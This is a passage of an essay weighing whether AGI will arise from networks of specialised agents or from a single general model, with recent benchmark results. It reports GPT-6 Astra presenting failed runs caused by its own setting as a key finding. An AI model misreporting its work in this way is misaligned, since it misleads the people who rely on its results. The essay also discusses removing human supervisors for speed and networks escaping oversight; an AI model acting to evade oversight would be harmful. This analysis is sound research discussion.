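The protocols that let agents from different firms find one another are recent. The AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, in 2024, and Google released its Agent2Agent protocol in 2025. According to *Distributional AGI Safety*, the spread of such standards may matter as much as progress in the agents. Adoption could still be slow. When firms took up electricity and computers, productivity dipped while they reorganised and rose afterwards. The network will stay sparse if agents are expensive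 to fit into a business, but if standards make this almost free, it could grow faster than the measures meant to keep it safe.

### The financial report

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits the request into tasks. It asks agent B, which can search, for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse the trend. Agent A then combines the results into a summary, completing an analysis that none of the agents could have done alone.

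The result depends heavily on A. Suppose the filings give revenue of $400 million, $440 million and $484 million in successive years. D should report steady growth of 10% a year. But if C misreads the second figure as $404 million, D will correctly calculate growth of 1% and then almost 20%, and growth will seem to have jumped. To catch the mistake, A has to find the jump suspicious and send C back to the filing. A could ask a fifth agent to check the figures, but would still have to know that they needed checking and decide which agent is right.

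A needs a working understanding of each kind of job it assigns, though it doesn't have to match every specialist, just as a human manager can supervise a lawyer without being one. But an orchestrator that could plan and check everything people routinely do would be fairly close to an AGI by itself, so the patchwork would depend on the kind of system it was supposed to precede.

The example is also weak because the four agents mostly divide up access to tools. A developer could give A a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code, as many single agents now have, and A could then write the whole report. The example therefore shows more clearly that A needs tools than that it needs other agents. A stronger example would involve a task that a language model can't do well even with ordinary tools, such as predicting a protein's shape, where a specialised model has learned from a different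 kind of data.

### The three-hour limit

The hypothesis also requires that no single agent reaches AGI first. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites agents' patchy skills and trouble with long tasks as evidence that they still had far to go. It puts the time horizon of most models on software work at under three hours. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

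That figure is out of date. In January 2026 the best result was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR (2026), the research organisation that developed the measure, had already found that results were rising at a steady exponential rate, and the rise continued through 2025. In January 2026 it revised its tests and raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

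Longer time horizons weaken one reason for needing a group, because an agent that can work for a day doesn't have to hand off as much of the job. They don't refute the hypothesis, since an agent that can program all day may be poor at other kinds of work. Better models also make better team members, so progress helps both the single system and the patchwork. Which reaches AGI first depends on whether teams remain substantially better than their best member.

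Whether AGI arrives first in a single system or in a network also depends on how it is defined. A single model might manage most cognitive tasks before any network could manage every task that people routinely perform. AGI would then have arrived first in a single system under DeepMind's looser definition, but could still arrive first in a network under the stricter one.

### Are specialists cheaper?

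Tomašev and colleagues also give an economic reason to expect many agents. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so a business that wants to sort its email will choose a cheaper model that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for routers, which are programs that send each task to a suitable agent. They add that a custom model might still cost slightly less even if the best general models became much cheaper.

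A slightly lower price may not be enough, because somebody has to build the specialist, test it and connect it to everything else. A specialist pays for itself only if

N × (g − s) > F

where N is the number of tasks, g and s are the costs per task of the general model and the specialist, and F is the fixed cost of having the specialist at all. Suppose a firm has a million tasks, the general model costs 10 cents for each, the specialist costs 2 cents, and F is $30,000. The specialist saves $80,000 and is clearly worth having. If both prices then fall to a tenth, the saving is only $8,000 and the firm should use the general model, although the specialist is still five times cheaper per task.

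Cheap general models weaken the cost argument, but how much depends on the number of tasks. Lower prices may lead the firm to use AI ten times as much, which would bring the saving back to $80,000. Specialists should therefore remain worth using for tasks that come up constantly, but they will be hard to justify for rare ones. A market would supply excellent agents for sorting email and leave the odd jobs to a general model. This is a serious problem for the patchwork hypothesis, because a system that does everything people do has to handle rare tasks too.

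If Drexler's service that develops services could build a specialist at almost no cost, F would be close to zero and even a rare task could have its own specialist. But then most of the general ability would lie in whatever builds the specialists. Drexler would say that this too is a collection of services, though it would have to understand almost any request well enough to design a specialist for it.

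The cheap option is often a general model too. AI companies sell small versions of their large models, and developers commonly make a specialist by training a general model further on a narrow subject. Price also only determines which system gets a job, and doesn't show whether the expensive system could have done all of them. For example, a hospital will hire an accountant even if one of its surgeons could do the accounts.

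### How a patchwork AGI might arrive

A patchwork AGI could form gradually, as companies add agents and the network covers more kinds of work. *Distributional AGI Safety* also allows for a sudden change. If a network already had an agent for nearly every task but sent much of the work to the wrong ones, a better orchestrator could make it far more capable without any improvement in the agents. A person or an automated process might install the new orchestrator. The network might not even need one if agents could look each other up and buy the skills they lacked.

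The size of such a jump would depend on how much ability went unused under the old arrangement. Tomašev and colleagues don't estimate this, so their argument shows that a sudden arrival is possible but gives little basis for judging how likely it is.

People might not notice if AGI arrived through a network of agents. A laboratory can run standard tests on a model before releasing it, but a network whose members belong to many firms has no release date, and nobody is responsible for testing the whole. Each agent could look unremarkable in its own tests. The researchers therefore propose monitoring what groups of agents can do, as well as individual agents. They worry most about networks that nobody planned, because a developer who deliberately built an AGI out of modules could add safeguards.

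Agents in a network can also hire people to do what the agents can't. Counting those people's work could make the idea trivial, because people with AI tools can already do everything that people do. Tomašev and colleagues address this by counting the network as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and pay people only for narrow expert or physical tasks. A network would qualify if its agents decided to open a shop and hired someone to paint the walls, but not if a shopkeeper used the same agents to run her own shop.

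This rule is sensible for judging whether people have lost control, but it is an odd test of ability. The agents in the two shops might be equally capable and differ only in who set their goal. People usually set agents' goals, so a very capable network could fail the test for that reason alone.

### Is human expertise an archipelago?

Some researchers would deny that a patchwork could be intelligent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less", as when a physicist uses the same inverse-square law to explain gravity and electric charge. On their view, a vast collection of specialised calculators would have many capabilities without being intelligent.

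In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that this standard would exclude most human thought. He thinks human expertise consists largely of separate skills that people build up through long practice, and that AGI could likewise be an "archipelago of experts" made up of millions of specialised modules.

He has plenty of evidence that expertise is narrow. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart patients. Radiologists, who search images for a living, are no better than other people at finding Waldo in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Expertise can even get in the way. When experimenters changed the rules of bridge, stronger players found it harder to adapt than weaker ones, and experienced accountants had more trouble than novices applying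 a new tax law.

People are also bad at carrying an idea from one subject to another. Gick and Holyoak had volunteers read a story about a general who captured a fortress by splitting up his army and sending small groups along different roads. They then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version of the experiment, only 3 of 15 volunteers found the solution when nobody told them the story was relevant. In another version, all the volunteers found it when the experimenters told them to use the story.

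Kilov makes a good case that narrow, brittle skills can be part of real intelligence, but it is a much bigger step to say that a collection of them is enough. The radiologists found Waldo about as well as anybody else, while a narrow machine that reads X-rays couldn't attempt the puzzle. Outside their specialities, experts rely on ordinary abilities to understand instructions, try something unfamiliar and eventually learn a new job. Kilov's evidence shows that expertise adds little to these abilities outside its own domain, but not that the abilities are themselves a collection of specialised skills.

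This matters most when a task needs several experts at once. Kilov describes his islands as joined only by "tenuous bridges", though he accepts that some human experts transfer ideas between fields. An archipelago with only tenuous bridges could answer a legal question and a medical one, but it might fail on a case of medical negligence, which requires seeing how the law and the medicine affect each other. In the tumour experiment, the volunteers had the knowledge they needed, but most of them used it only after someone pointed out the connection. A good orchestrator would have to supply such hints, and Kilov doesn't explain where it would get them. Drexler and the DeepMind researchers at least propose ways to match tasks with skills.

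Kilov also suggests that current language models work like vast collections of specialised patterns. If he is right, even a complete archipelago could be a single system, one model trained by one company.

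## The case that a general system arises directly

Supporters of the direct view start roughly from Kilov's conclusion. They argue that if one model can hold millions of specialised skills, nobody needs to collect those skills from a network of separate products. A laboratory can train a single system that becomes an AGI, and perhaps a superintelligence, before any group of lesser systems does. These supporters disagree about much else, including whether language models are the right basis for such a system.

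### General methods and general models

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) found the same pattern across seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first, but progress levelled off and rivals who relied on search and learning overtook them. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 won by searching deeply through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs beat those that used expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that because computing keeps getting cheaper, a method that can use more of it will eventually beat one that depends on what people already know.

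The trend he relied on has continued. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together, these increase effective computing about 11-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold.

In the bitter lesson, Sutton recommends general methods, but the chess and Go programs he cites were narrow systems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, used a single method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi to a superhuman standard, but it produced a separate network for each game. A thousand specialist systems, all trained by the same method, would therefore fit the bitter lesson. Genewein and colleagues also point out that extra computing does little for crude search, even in chess. The big gains came from searching more efficiently,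 for example by learning to estimate how good a position is without playing it out.

So the direct view needs a further claim, that training one system on many tasks makes it better or cheaper at each of them. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (the initials stand for "comprehensive AI services") argues for this from foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to particular jobs. Drexler published his report just before these models took over the field. The essay imagines that automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion, whereas a general model costs $999 billion to create and $1 billion to adapt to each task. For n tasks, the totals in billions of dollars are:

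separate systems: 1,000 × n

one general model: 999 + n

Separate systems and a general model cost the same for one task, but for a hundred tasks the separate systems cost $100 trillion and the general model about $1.1 trillion. Most tasks would then be automated at around the same time, because whoever could afford to automate the first could soon afford to automate nearly all of them.

The figures are invented, and the result depends on how much of the cost the tasks share. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, a hundred tasks would still cost about $50 trillion, and automation would spread slowly from the most profitable jobs to the least. The essay also concedes that generality comes in degrees, since each GPT model was more general than the last. It estimated in 2023 that a model that can automate almost everything would take between 100,000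 and 10 billion times as much computation to train as one that can automate a few valuable tasks. The transition would be fast at the lower figure but might not be at the higher one.

Drexler's defenders can reasonably reply that foundation models fit his framework. He expected developers to start from generic components, as foundation models are, and train them for particular applications. The essay itself agrees that companies will shrink and specialise their models to make them cheaper to run. A translation service, for example, doesn't need most of what a chief executive needs to know. This reply supports Drexler's prediction that there will be many different AI products, but not the idea that general ability comes from the collection, because most of the ability was already in the model that the products share.

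### Work that doesn't divide neatly

Many jobs can't be divided among separate services. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the example of writing those comments. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, and he kept revising that impression as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

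Ngo accepts that an AI can have parts but objects to people choosing them, because nobody understands thinking well enough to choose them well. In 2019, systems that learned how to organise a task were already beating systems in which engineers had specified what each part did. Drexler can't call the learned parts services, because his proposal depends on each service having a known job. Without that requirement, Ngo wrote, each lobe of the human brain would also count as a service.

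Ngo also noticed that people use much the same mental abilities for most tasks. If thousands of services all have to read, plan and weigh evidence, it is wasteful to build those abilities separately for each one. A single system with all of them could also learn a new job quickly, without having to be retrained. Foundation models have since borne out much of this argument. In other respects Ngo was closer to Drexler. He thought AI services might well replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs long before a single superhuman AGI existed, perhaps because AI would learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without learning to reason in general.

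The writer Gwern examined a different division of labour, between an AI that only gives advice and a person who acts on it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that this arrangement won't last, because the person slows everything down. The reasoning uses Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that also applies to any process with several steps. If h is the share of the time taken by a step that nobody can speed up, then

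maximum speed-up = 1 / h

however fast everything else becomes. A trading firm whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision can never become more than twice as fast, so a firm without a supervisor will beat it. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where each player uses a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and people contributed by choosing among the moves they suggested. By about 2007 games increasingly turned on human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

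The same rule applies when AI systems hand work to one another, but the limit is much less severe. If messages between agents take up 2% of the time, the team can still become up to fifty times faster. Lost information is probably a bigger problem than lost time, as it would have been for Ngo's essay. Copies of one model can share their complete memories, but agents built on different models usually have to communicate in text. Dividing work therefore loses the least in networks that are hardest to distinguish from a single system.

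Gwern also argues that agents learn better than passive tools because they can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that the records didn't contain. Similarly, a robot arm that moved at random would almost never grip anything, so a recording of its movements would teach very little about gripping. An arm that can try something, see what happens and adjust will learn much faster. AI companies have moved in this direction. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), have begun to use as much computing as the first stage, or more.

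But an agent doesn't have to be general. AlphaGo was an agent and could only play Go. A network of specialised agents would have every advantage Gwern describes, as long as no person had to approve each step. His essay is a strong argument against limiting AI to giving advice, but a much weaker one for putting all the work into one system.

Drexler thinks dividing the work has benefits that a unified agent would lose. People who develop complicated products ask for competing proposals, send designs to independent reviewers and pay testers to attack them. These checks require participants who don't share the designer's blind spots or interests, and a single agent checking its own work can't provide that independence. He also thinks people can stay in charge without slowing research down. Basic research needs little human intervention because new algorithms don't affect the outside world until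 someone applies them. In applications, the client's guidance is part of the service.

Foundation models weaken the otherwise good point about independent checking. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* predicts that most important AIs will be modified versions of a few base models, and that a problem in a base model may carry over to everything developers make from it. Two services built on the same base model may therefore have the same blind spot. Companies that want an independent check will have to buy a service that uses a competing developer's base model.

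### The human brain as a precedent

People can do all the jobs that an AGI is supposed to do, each with only one brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes bases a version of the direct view on this fact. He thinks the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs more or less the same learning algorithm everywhere. In his view, this algorithm starts out knowing almost nothing and learns vision, language and planning from experience.

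Byrnes concludes that a fairly compact recipe for general learning exists, and the size of the human genome supports him. The genome has about three billion letters, each of which can carry at most two bits of information, so it would fit into about 750 megabytes. That has to cover the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. Evolution also can't have equipped people with a special module for designing rockets, since our ancestors had no use for one, yet people with essentially the same brains as early farmers have been to the Moon. Eight billion people share one brain design, and if one of them wants to become an industrial designer, she can learn how without needing a new type of brain.

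Not everyone agrees that the brain works this way. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the "universal learner" hypothesis with "evolved modularity", in which the brain is a messy collection of inherited mechanisms and general learning happens only in particular modules, if at all. If evolved modularity is right, the brain is rather like a set of Drexler's services. It would still be a single general system, but evolution would have had to assemble it from parts first, which is closer to what the linked-systems view predicts.

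Byrnes expects AGI to come from a more brain-like algorithm that somebody has yet to discover, not from language models. He thinks a small team could then take its system from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. So he can't use the success of language models as evidence for his view, and people who expect those models to keep improving can't easily use his argument about the cortex. Both camps expect one system to be general, but they disagree about which kind it will be. Genewein and colleagues take a position between them. They describe a fairly broad consensus that the present method needs additions before it can produce AGI, such as better memory and the ability to keep learning after training, but they expect many of these to be extensions of current models.

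Drexler accepts that human-like learning may be essential for developing general intelligence, but he argues that learning and competence are different and have to go together only in people. A newborn baby has an enormous capacity to learn but can do almost nothing. A surgeon can't separate her skill from her ability to learn, but engineers can use one system to learn a skill and then transfer it to another that doesn't learn at all.

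Human experience fits his picture in another way. A human brain can learn almost any job, but none has learned them all, so people divide the work. The precedent shows that one system can learn any job, but not that it will do them all. The limit on how much one brain can learn matters less for AI, though, because software can learn far more than a person can in a lifetime.

The remaining disagreement is about how closely AI research resembles evolution. Drexler thinks engineering is very different from evolution, because engineers work by combining and improving components. Ngo suspects that progress in AI owes more to large amounts of computing and half-random experiments than to principled design. If so, AI research resembles evolution, and we should give more weight to the fact that evolution produced general intelligence only in individuals. The history of deep learning gives Ngo some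 support, but engineers also choose what to search for, and they can search for components instead of a single general system.

### Could AI close its own gaps?

A model that is excellent at some things and poor at others could lead to a single system with no gaps, without being linked to other systems. If it is good enough at AI research, it could find its own weaknesses, create training material for them and produce a successor that no longer has them. This applies Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to a system's own weaknesses.

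Language models already do some of this work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses them to write variations on a program, tests each one automatically and builds on the best. Genewein and colleagues credit it with faster ways of multiplying matrices, a calculation that neural networks perform constantly, and with improvements to computer chip circuits. Models can also produce training material for their successors. Developers can have a model spend extra computation on hard questions, then train the next model on the better answers so that it needs less computation to reach them. AlphaZero improved at chess and Go in much the same way.

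*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) is a scenario in which a company's models take over its AI research during 2027, each generation helps design the next, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. It shows how a single company could get from uneven models to a superintelligence without assembling a network of outside systems, though a scenario isn't evidence that any of this will happen.

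How quickly such a process would go depends on the way each improvement affects the next. Suppose a system's ability A starts at 1 and grows at 50% a year. If the rate stays at 50%, growth is exponential:

A(t) = e^(0.5t)

After two years A is about 2.7. But if better systems do better research, the rate may rise in proportion to A. Growth is then hyperbolic:

A(t) = 1 / (1 − 0.5t)

This gives 2 after one year, 4 after eighteen months and infinity after two years. Genewein and colleagues expect the curve to flatten long before then. Researchers who think at superhuman speed still have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to make chips, and discoveries may get harder as the easy ones run out.

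The evaluation problem is a more serious objection to the idea that AI will close its own gaps. A system can improve itself only at things it can measure. A computer can check a proof or run a program within moments, so a laboratory can give a model millions of attempts and reward the good ones. Nobody has a comparable test for wise advice or good judgement in an unfamiliar situation. Automated research would probably improve the most easily measured skills first, which could make a system's abilities more uneven before they became more even. AI may eventually help to build better tests, but nobody knows whether they will be general enough.

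A reader commenting on *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* raises a related doubt. Much current AI research consists of trying things and keeping what works. AI that became superhuman at this would be superhuman at only one style of research, and extra intelligence may bring steeply declining returns there. AlphaEvolve works this way, trying many variations and keeping the ones that score best. It has found algorithms that people had missed, but improving a program against a fixed score is a long way from inventing a new approach to AI.

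Drexler replies that Good's self-improving machine looks simple only because it treats an entire research and development process as a single unit, when that process consists of separate jobs that separate systems could do. AlphaEvolve already divides the work, with language models proposing programs and separate evaluators testing them. Drexler seems right about how the research may be organised, but that doesn't settle what the research will produce. If a laboratory wants a single general model without weak spots, a team of specialised programs could design it, just as a team of engineers can design a single engine.

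### How specialists and general models have fared

Since the arguments leave so much open, it helps to look at fields where people have built both kinds of system.

In 2024, specialized systems were ahead of general ones in mathematics. Google DeepMind tested two systems on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof combined a language model with the learning method of AlphaZero and wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

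A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours per session. DeepMind had given its model some extra preparation for the contest, including a collection of good solutions. Aristotle, a specialist system that Harmonic built around Lean, also solved five problems in 2025, so the general models had caught up with the specialists but hadn't clearly passed them.

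Newer results have since superseded these. Genewein and colleagues list several feats of frontier AI from 2026, including OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. They also mention a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them written in Lean, so general models now use the proof checker that AlphaProof depended on.

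Something similar happened in programming. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two of the company's systems on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Engineers made the first, o1-ioi, by giving the general model o1 extra training in programming and adding a procedure designed for the contest. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi generated thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that behaved alike and ranked the groups to decide what to submit. Under contest rules it scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. In place of that procedure, the later general model o3 had only a simple rule for choosing which attempts to submit. It scored 396, well above the threshold for gold. It had learned to check its work without anyone telling it how, for instance by writing a slow but simple program and comparing that program's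 answers with those of its faster solution.

This is a small example of the bitter lesson, because training replaced a procedure engineers had worked out by hand. By 2026 programming contests were no longer much of a test for AI. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated the 500,000-line program Bun into another programming language in under two weeks, and that AI found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

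In 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model. Slightly more than half of its training text came from financial sources, including Bloomberg's own archive. Later that year Li and colleagues, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared its published results with those of OpenAI's general model GPT-4. On a test with chains of questions about the figures in company reports, BloombergGPT got 43% right and GPT-4 got 76%. A much older kind of statistical model, trained on similar documents, did better than GPT-4 at picking out the names of people and companies in financial agreements. Both language models are long out of date, and reading reports is only a small part of work in finance.

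These comparisons don't isolate the effect of generality, because the general models that won in mathematics and programming came later than the specialists, and GPT-4 was a much more expensive model than BloombergGPT. A fair test would train a specialist and a general model at the same time and at the same cost. Still, the comparisons show a practical problem with specialists, which take time and money to build. In fields where most of the knowledge exists as text or code, the next general model has often caught up before the specialist has paid for itself.

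The specialist systems were also partly general. AlphaProof contained a language model, o1-ioi was a modified version of o1, and nearly half of BloombergGPT's training text was general. Their developers had already found that broad training helps with a narrow task.

### One system or several?

Specialist systems have done much better where the important information isn't text. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that biologists had worked out over decades of experiments. GraphCast, a weather model that Lam and colleagues described in 2023, learned from about forty years of weather records. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip and beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures its developers compared. In chess, a free program on a phone can beat any human player, and there is no reason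 to use an enormous language model that would do the same job more slowly.

In each of these fields the answer is a set of exact numbers or moves, and a specialised network can produce it quickly from data in a very regular form. A general model gains little from learning to do this internally when it can run the specialist as a tool. Drexler predicted that if developers train a system with access to an efficient outside resource, it won't develop the same ability itself.

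Suppose a general model receives a question about a new drug, runs AlphaFold, reads the result and recommends an experiment. Drexler would count at least two services. Genewein and colleagues treat the use of such tools as a natural extension of a single AGI, which could delegate subtasks that need superhuman precision. Their view fits ordinary usage, since we count an accountant with a calculator as one accountant even though the calculator is far better at arithmetic.

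AlphaFold alone can't decide that a protein is worth studying, explain its own output or answer a question about tax. The general model can do all of that without AlphaFold, though its advice about the drug would be worse. The general ability is therefore in the model, and AlphaFold adds superhuman performance at one step. This supports the direct view about where generality comes from, but it also partly supports the linked-systems view, because the superhuman prediction came from connecting two systems.

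The test gives a different answer when the parts depend on each other equally. If a legal model and a medical model can judge a negligence case only by debating it with each other, neither has the ability alone, so it makes sense to credit the pair. Who made the tool also matters. A general model that writes and runs its own chess engine has produced the ability itself, even though the engine is a separate program.

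In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, people argued in 2023 about whether the millions of running copies of GPT-4 were one AI or many. One side said that the copies had the same values and memories, received upgrades together and had no rival factions, so if they took over the world, they would do it together. The other side replied that copies with different instructions behaved differently and weren't working together towards any goal. They said each copy did a limited job for a customer, much as Drexler had described.

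The two sides were counting for different reasons. Someone who wants to know where an ability came from should count models, because a thousand copies contain no skill that the first one lacked. The risk of a conspiracy depends on whether the copies share goals and can communicate. That can change from one week to the next while the model stays the same, because an owner may give agents their own memories and instructions, or connect agents that used to work separately. Bostrom allowed for such changes in *Superintelligence*, where he suggested that an increasingly integrated collective might eventually become a single unified intellect.

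### General systems first, networks afterwards

The direct view and the linked-systems view can both be right if they apply to different steps. A laboratory could build an AGI directly, and superintelligence could then come from large numbers of AGIs working together. Genewein and colleagues describe this as one of several possible routes, without predicting that it will be the one that matters.

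One argument starts from a hypothetical in which millions or billions of copies of a human-level AGI each run many times faster than a person thinks. No copy would be cleverer than an ordinary human, but it would be hard to deny that together they were a superintelligence. Bostrom called something like this a collective superintelligence, and thought it would do best on problems that split easily into parts its members can work on separately.

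Such a population could work as a market or under central direction, like the groups of less capable agents that Tomašev and colleagues describe. Genewein and colleagues add that a fully automated company might become a "group agent", with beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members.

Specialist systems would still exist, but they would be made from general ones. An owner could give one copy of an AGI the equivalent of many lifetimes of simulated practice in a single subject, then copy the result as often as needed and switch the copies off when demand fell. Drexler expected the opposite order, in which specialists would come first and together add up to general intelligence.

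How much linking models matters depends on whether individual models keep improving. Genewein and colleagues describe an "abstraction barrier" that might stop them. Today's models learn mostly from concepts people have already worked out, and may be poor at forming new ones from raw data. If individual models levelled off near human ability for this reason, organising them into groups could still make them much more capable collectively, as it did for people. If there is no such barrier, a single model might reach superintelligence on its own, and a network would be a convenient way of using it.

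Groups might also improve themselves. When members specialise, they waste less effort, and they can use the effort they save to add members or do kinds of work that the group previously lacked the resources to do. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to spend his days farming and hunting, even if he had every physics book. Human ability grew greatly in this way, although human brains hardly changed.

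If superintelligence arose this way, Schneider would be partly right. It would come from linked systems, as she told Markowitz, but those systems would be AGIs in DeepMind's sense, so watching for AGI would not have been a distraction.

The comparison with human society may not carry over to AI. People specialise because they have different training and a single lifetime to use it. In most of today's groups of agents, the specialists are one general model with different instructions, and Genewein and colleagues note that the gains often come from doing many things at once rather than from specialisation. They leave open how far a group of near-identical models can become more intelligent than its members.

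## How uneven today's systems are

Schneider's first claim is that present AI is far above people at some things and well below them at others. It is the easiest of her four claims to test. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Results from late 2026 mostly support her, but the weaknesses are smaller than the word "savant" suggests, and some are shrinking fast.

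### Research mathematics and coffee mugs

The fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the newsletter Latent Space; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for it to distinguish between them.

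Models of this kind still sometimes fail at simple tasks, such as counting coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one recent model had got wrong. One question shows a picture of mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those in each family test the same skill with different details. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools such as search or code.

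On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers also wanted to know how often a model would get a whole family right if it had to answer each question correctly four times in a row. If a model gave c correct answers in its six attempts at a question, the chance that four attempts picked from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. With five correct answers out of six, this is 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score, so a model that answers 23 of its 24 attempts correctly gets only one third for that family. The five best models averaged 86% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74%.

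It isn't clear that people would score higher than 86% on these easy questions. Four people answered the original question in each family, also without tools, and were right 91% of the time. The best models beat them on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed every question that more than one of the four people missed. Nobody tested the people for consistency. Someone with an independent 91% chance of getting each answer right would get sixteen in a row about 22% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because mistakes tend to cluster on the same questions, but the benchmark can't show that models are less reliable than people.

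It does show that people and models find different things hard. Before the researchers removed any questions, people did worst on mathematics and following procedures (76%) and best on questions about pictures (84%). The models averaged 98% on mathematics and procedures and 83% on pictures. The scores for people and models don't come from identical sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. Across nineteen narrower categories, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest categories for people.

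This reversal is much better evidence for Schneider than the mistakes are. The researchers chose questions that a model had already got wrong, so we can learn little from the benchmark about how often models make silly mistakes in ordinary use. But those questions could have been hard for people too, and most of them weren't.

### Office work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on longer work than answering a question about a picture, which takes a person about a minute. The models did tasks that Epoch's own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the test covered six models and eleven tasks. The graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee, and a model had to meet all of them before Epoch would hand over the task.

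The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite seeing many examples of Epoch's graphics, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

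Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and rated their own output above better work by people.

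Models score even lower on other tests of professional work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covered eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12%. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes projects that would take weeks and require information scattered across thousands of emails, messages and data files. Claude Fable 5, the best model at the time, met every criterion on 3% of them.

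Scores like that last one depend heavily on the scoring rule. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of a task's twenty criteria will meet all twenty only 36% of the time. The standard of comparison also matters. Most people couldn't design a chip or do the work of Epoch's researchers without training, so a model that falls short of a specialist may still be ahead of the median human, which is all that Genewein and colleagues require of an AGI. Still, these tests show that skill at hard, well-defined problems doesn't guarantee skill at the vaguer work around them, such as noticing that an experiment has gone wrong.

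### A profile of ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure the whole pattern at once. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they borrowed the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human mental tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and the researchers chose ten:

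- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
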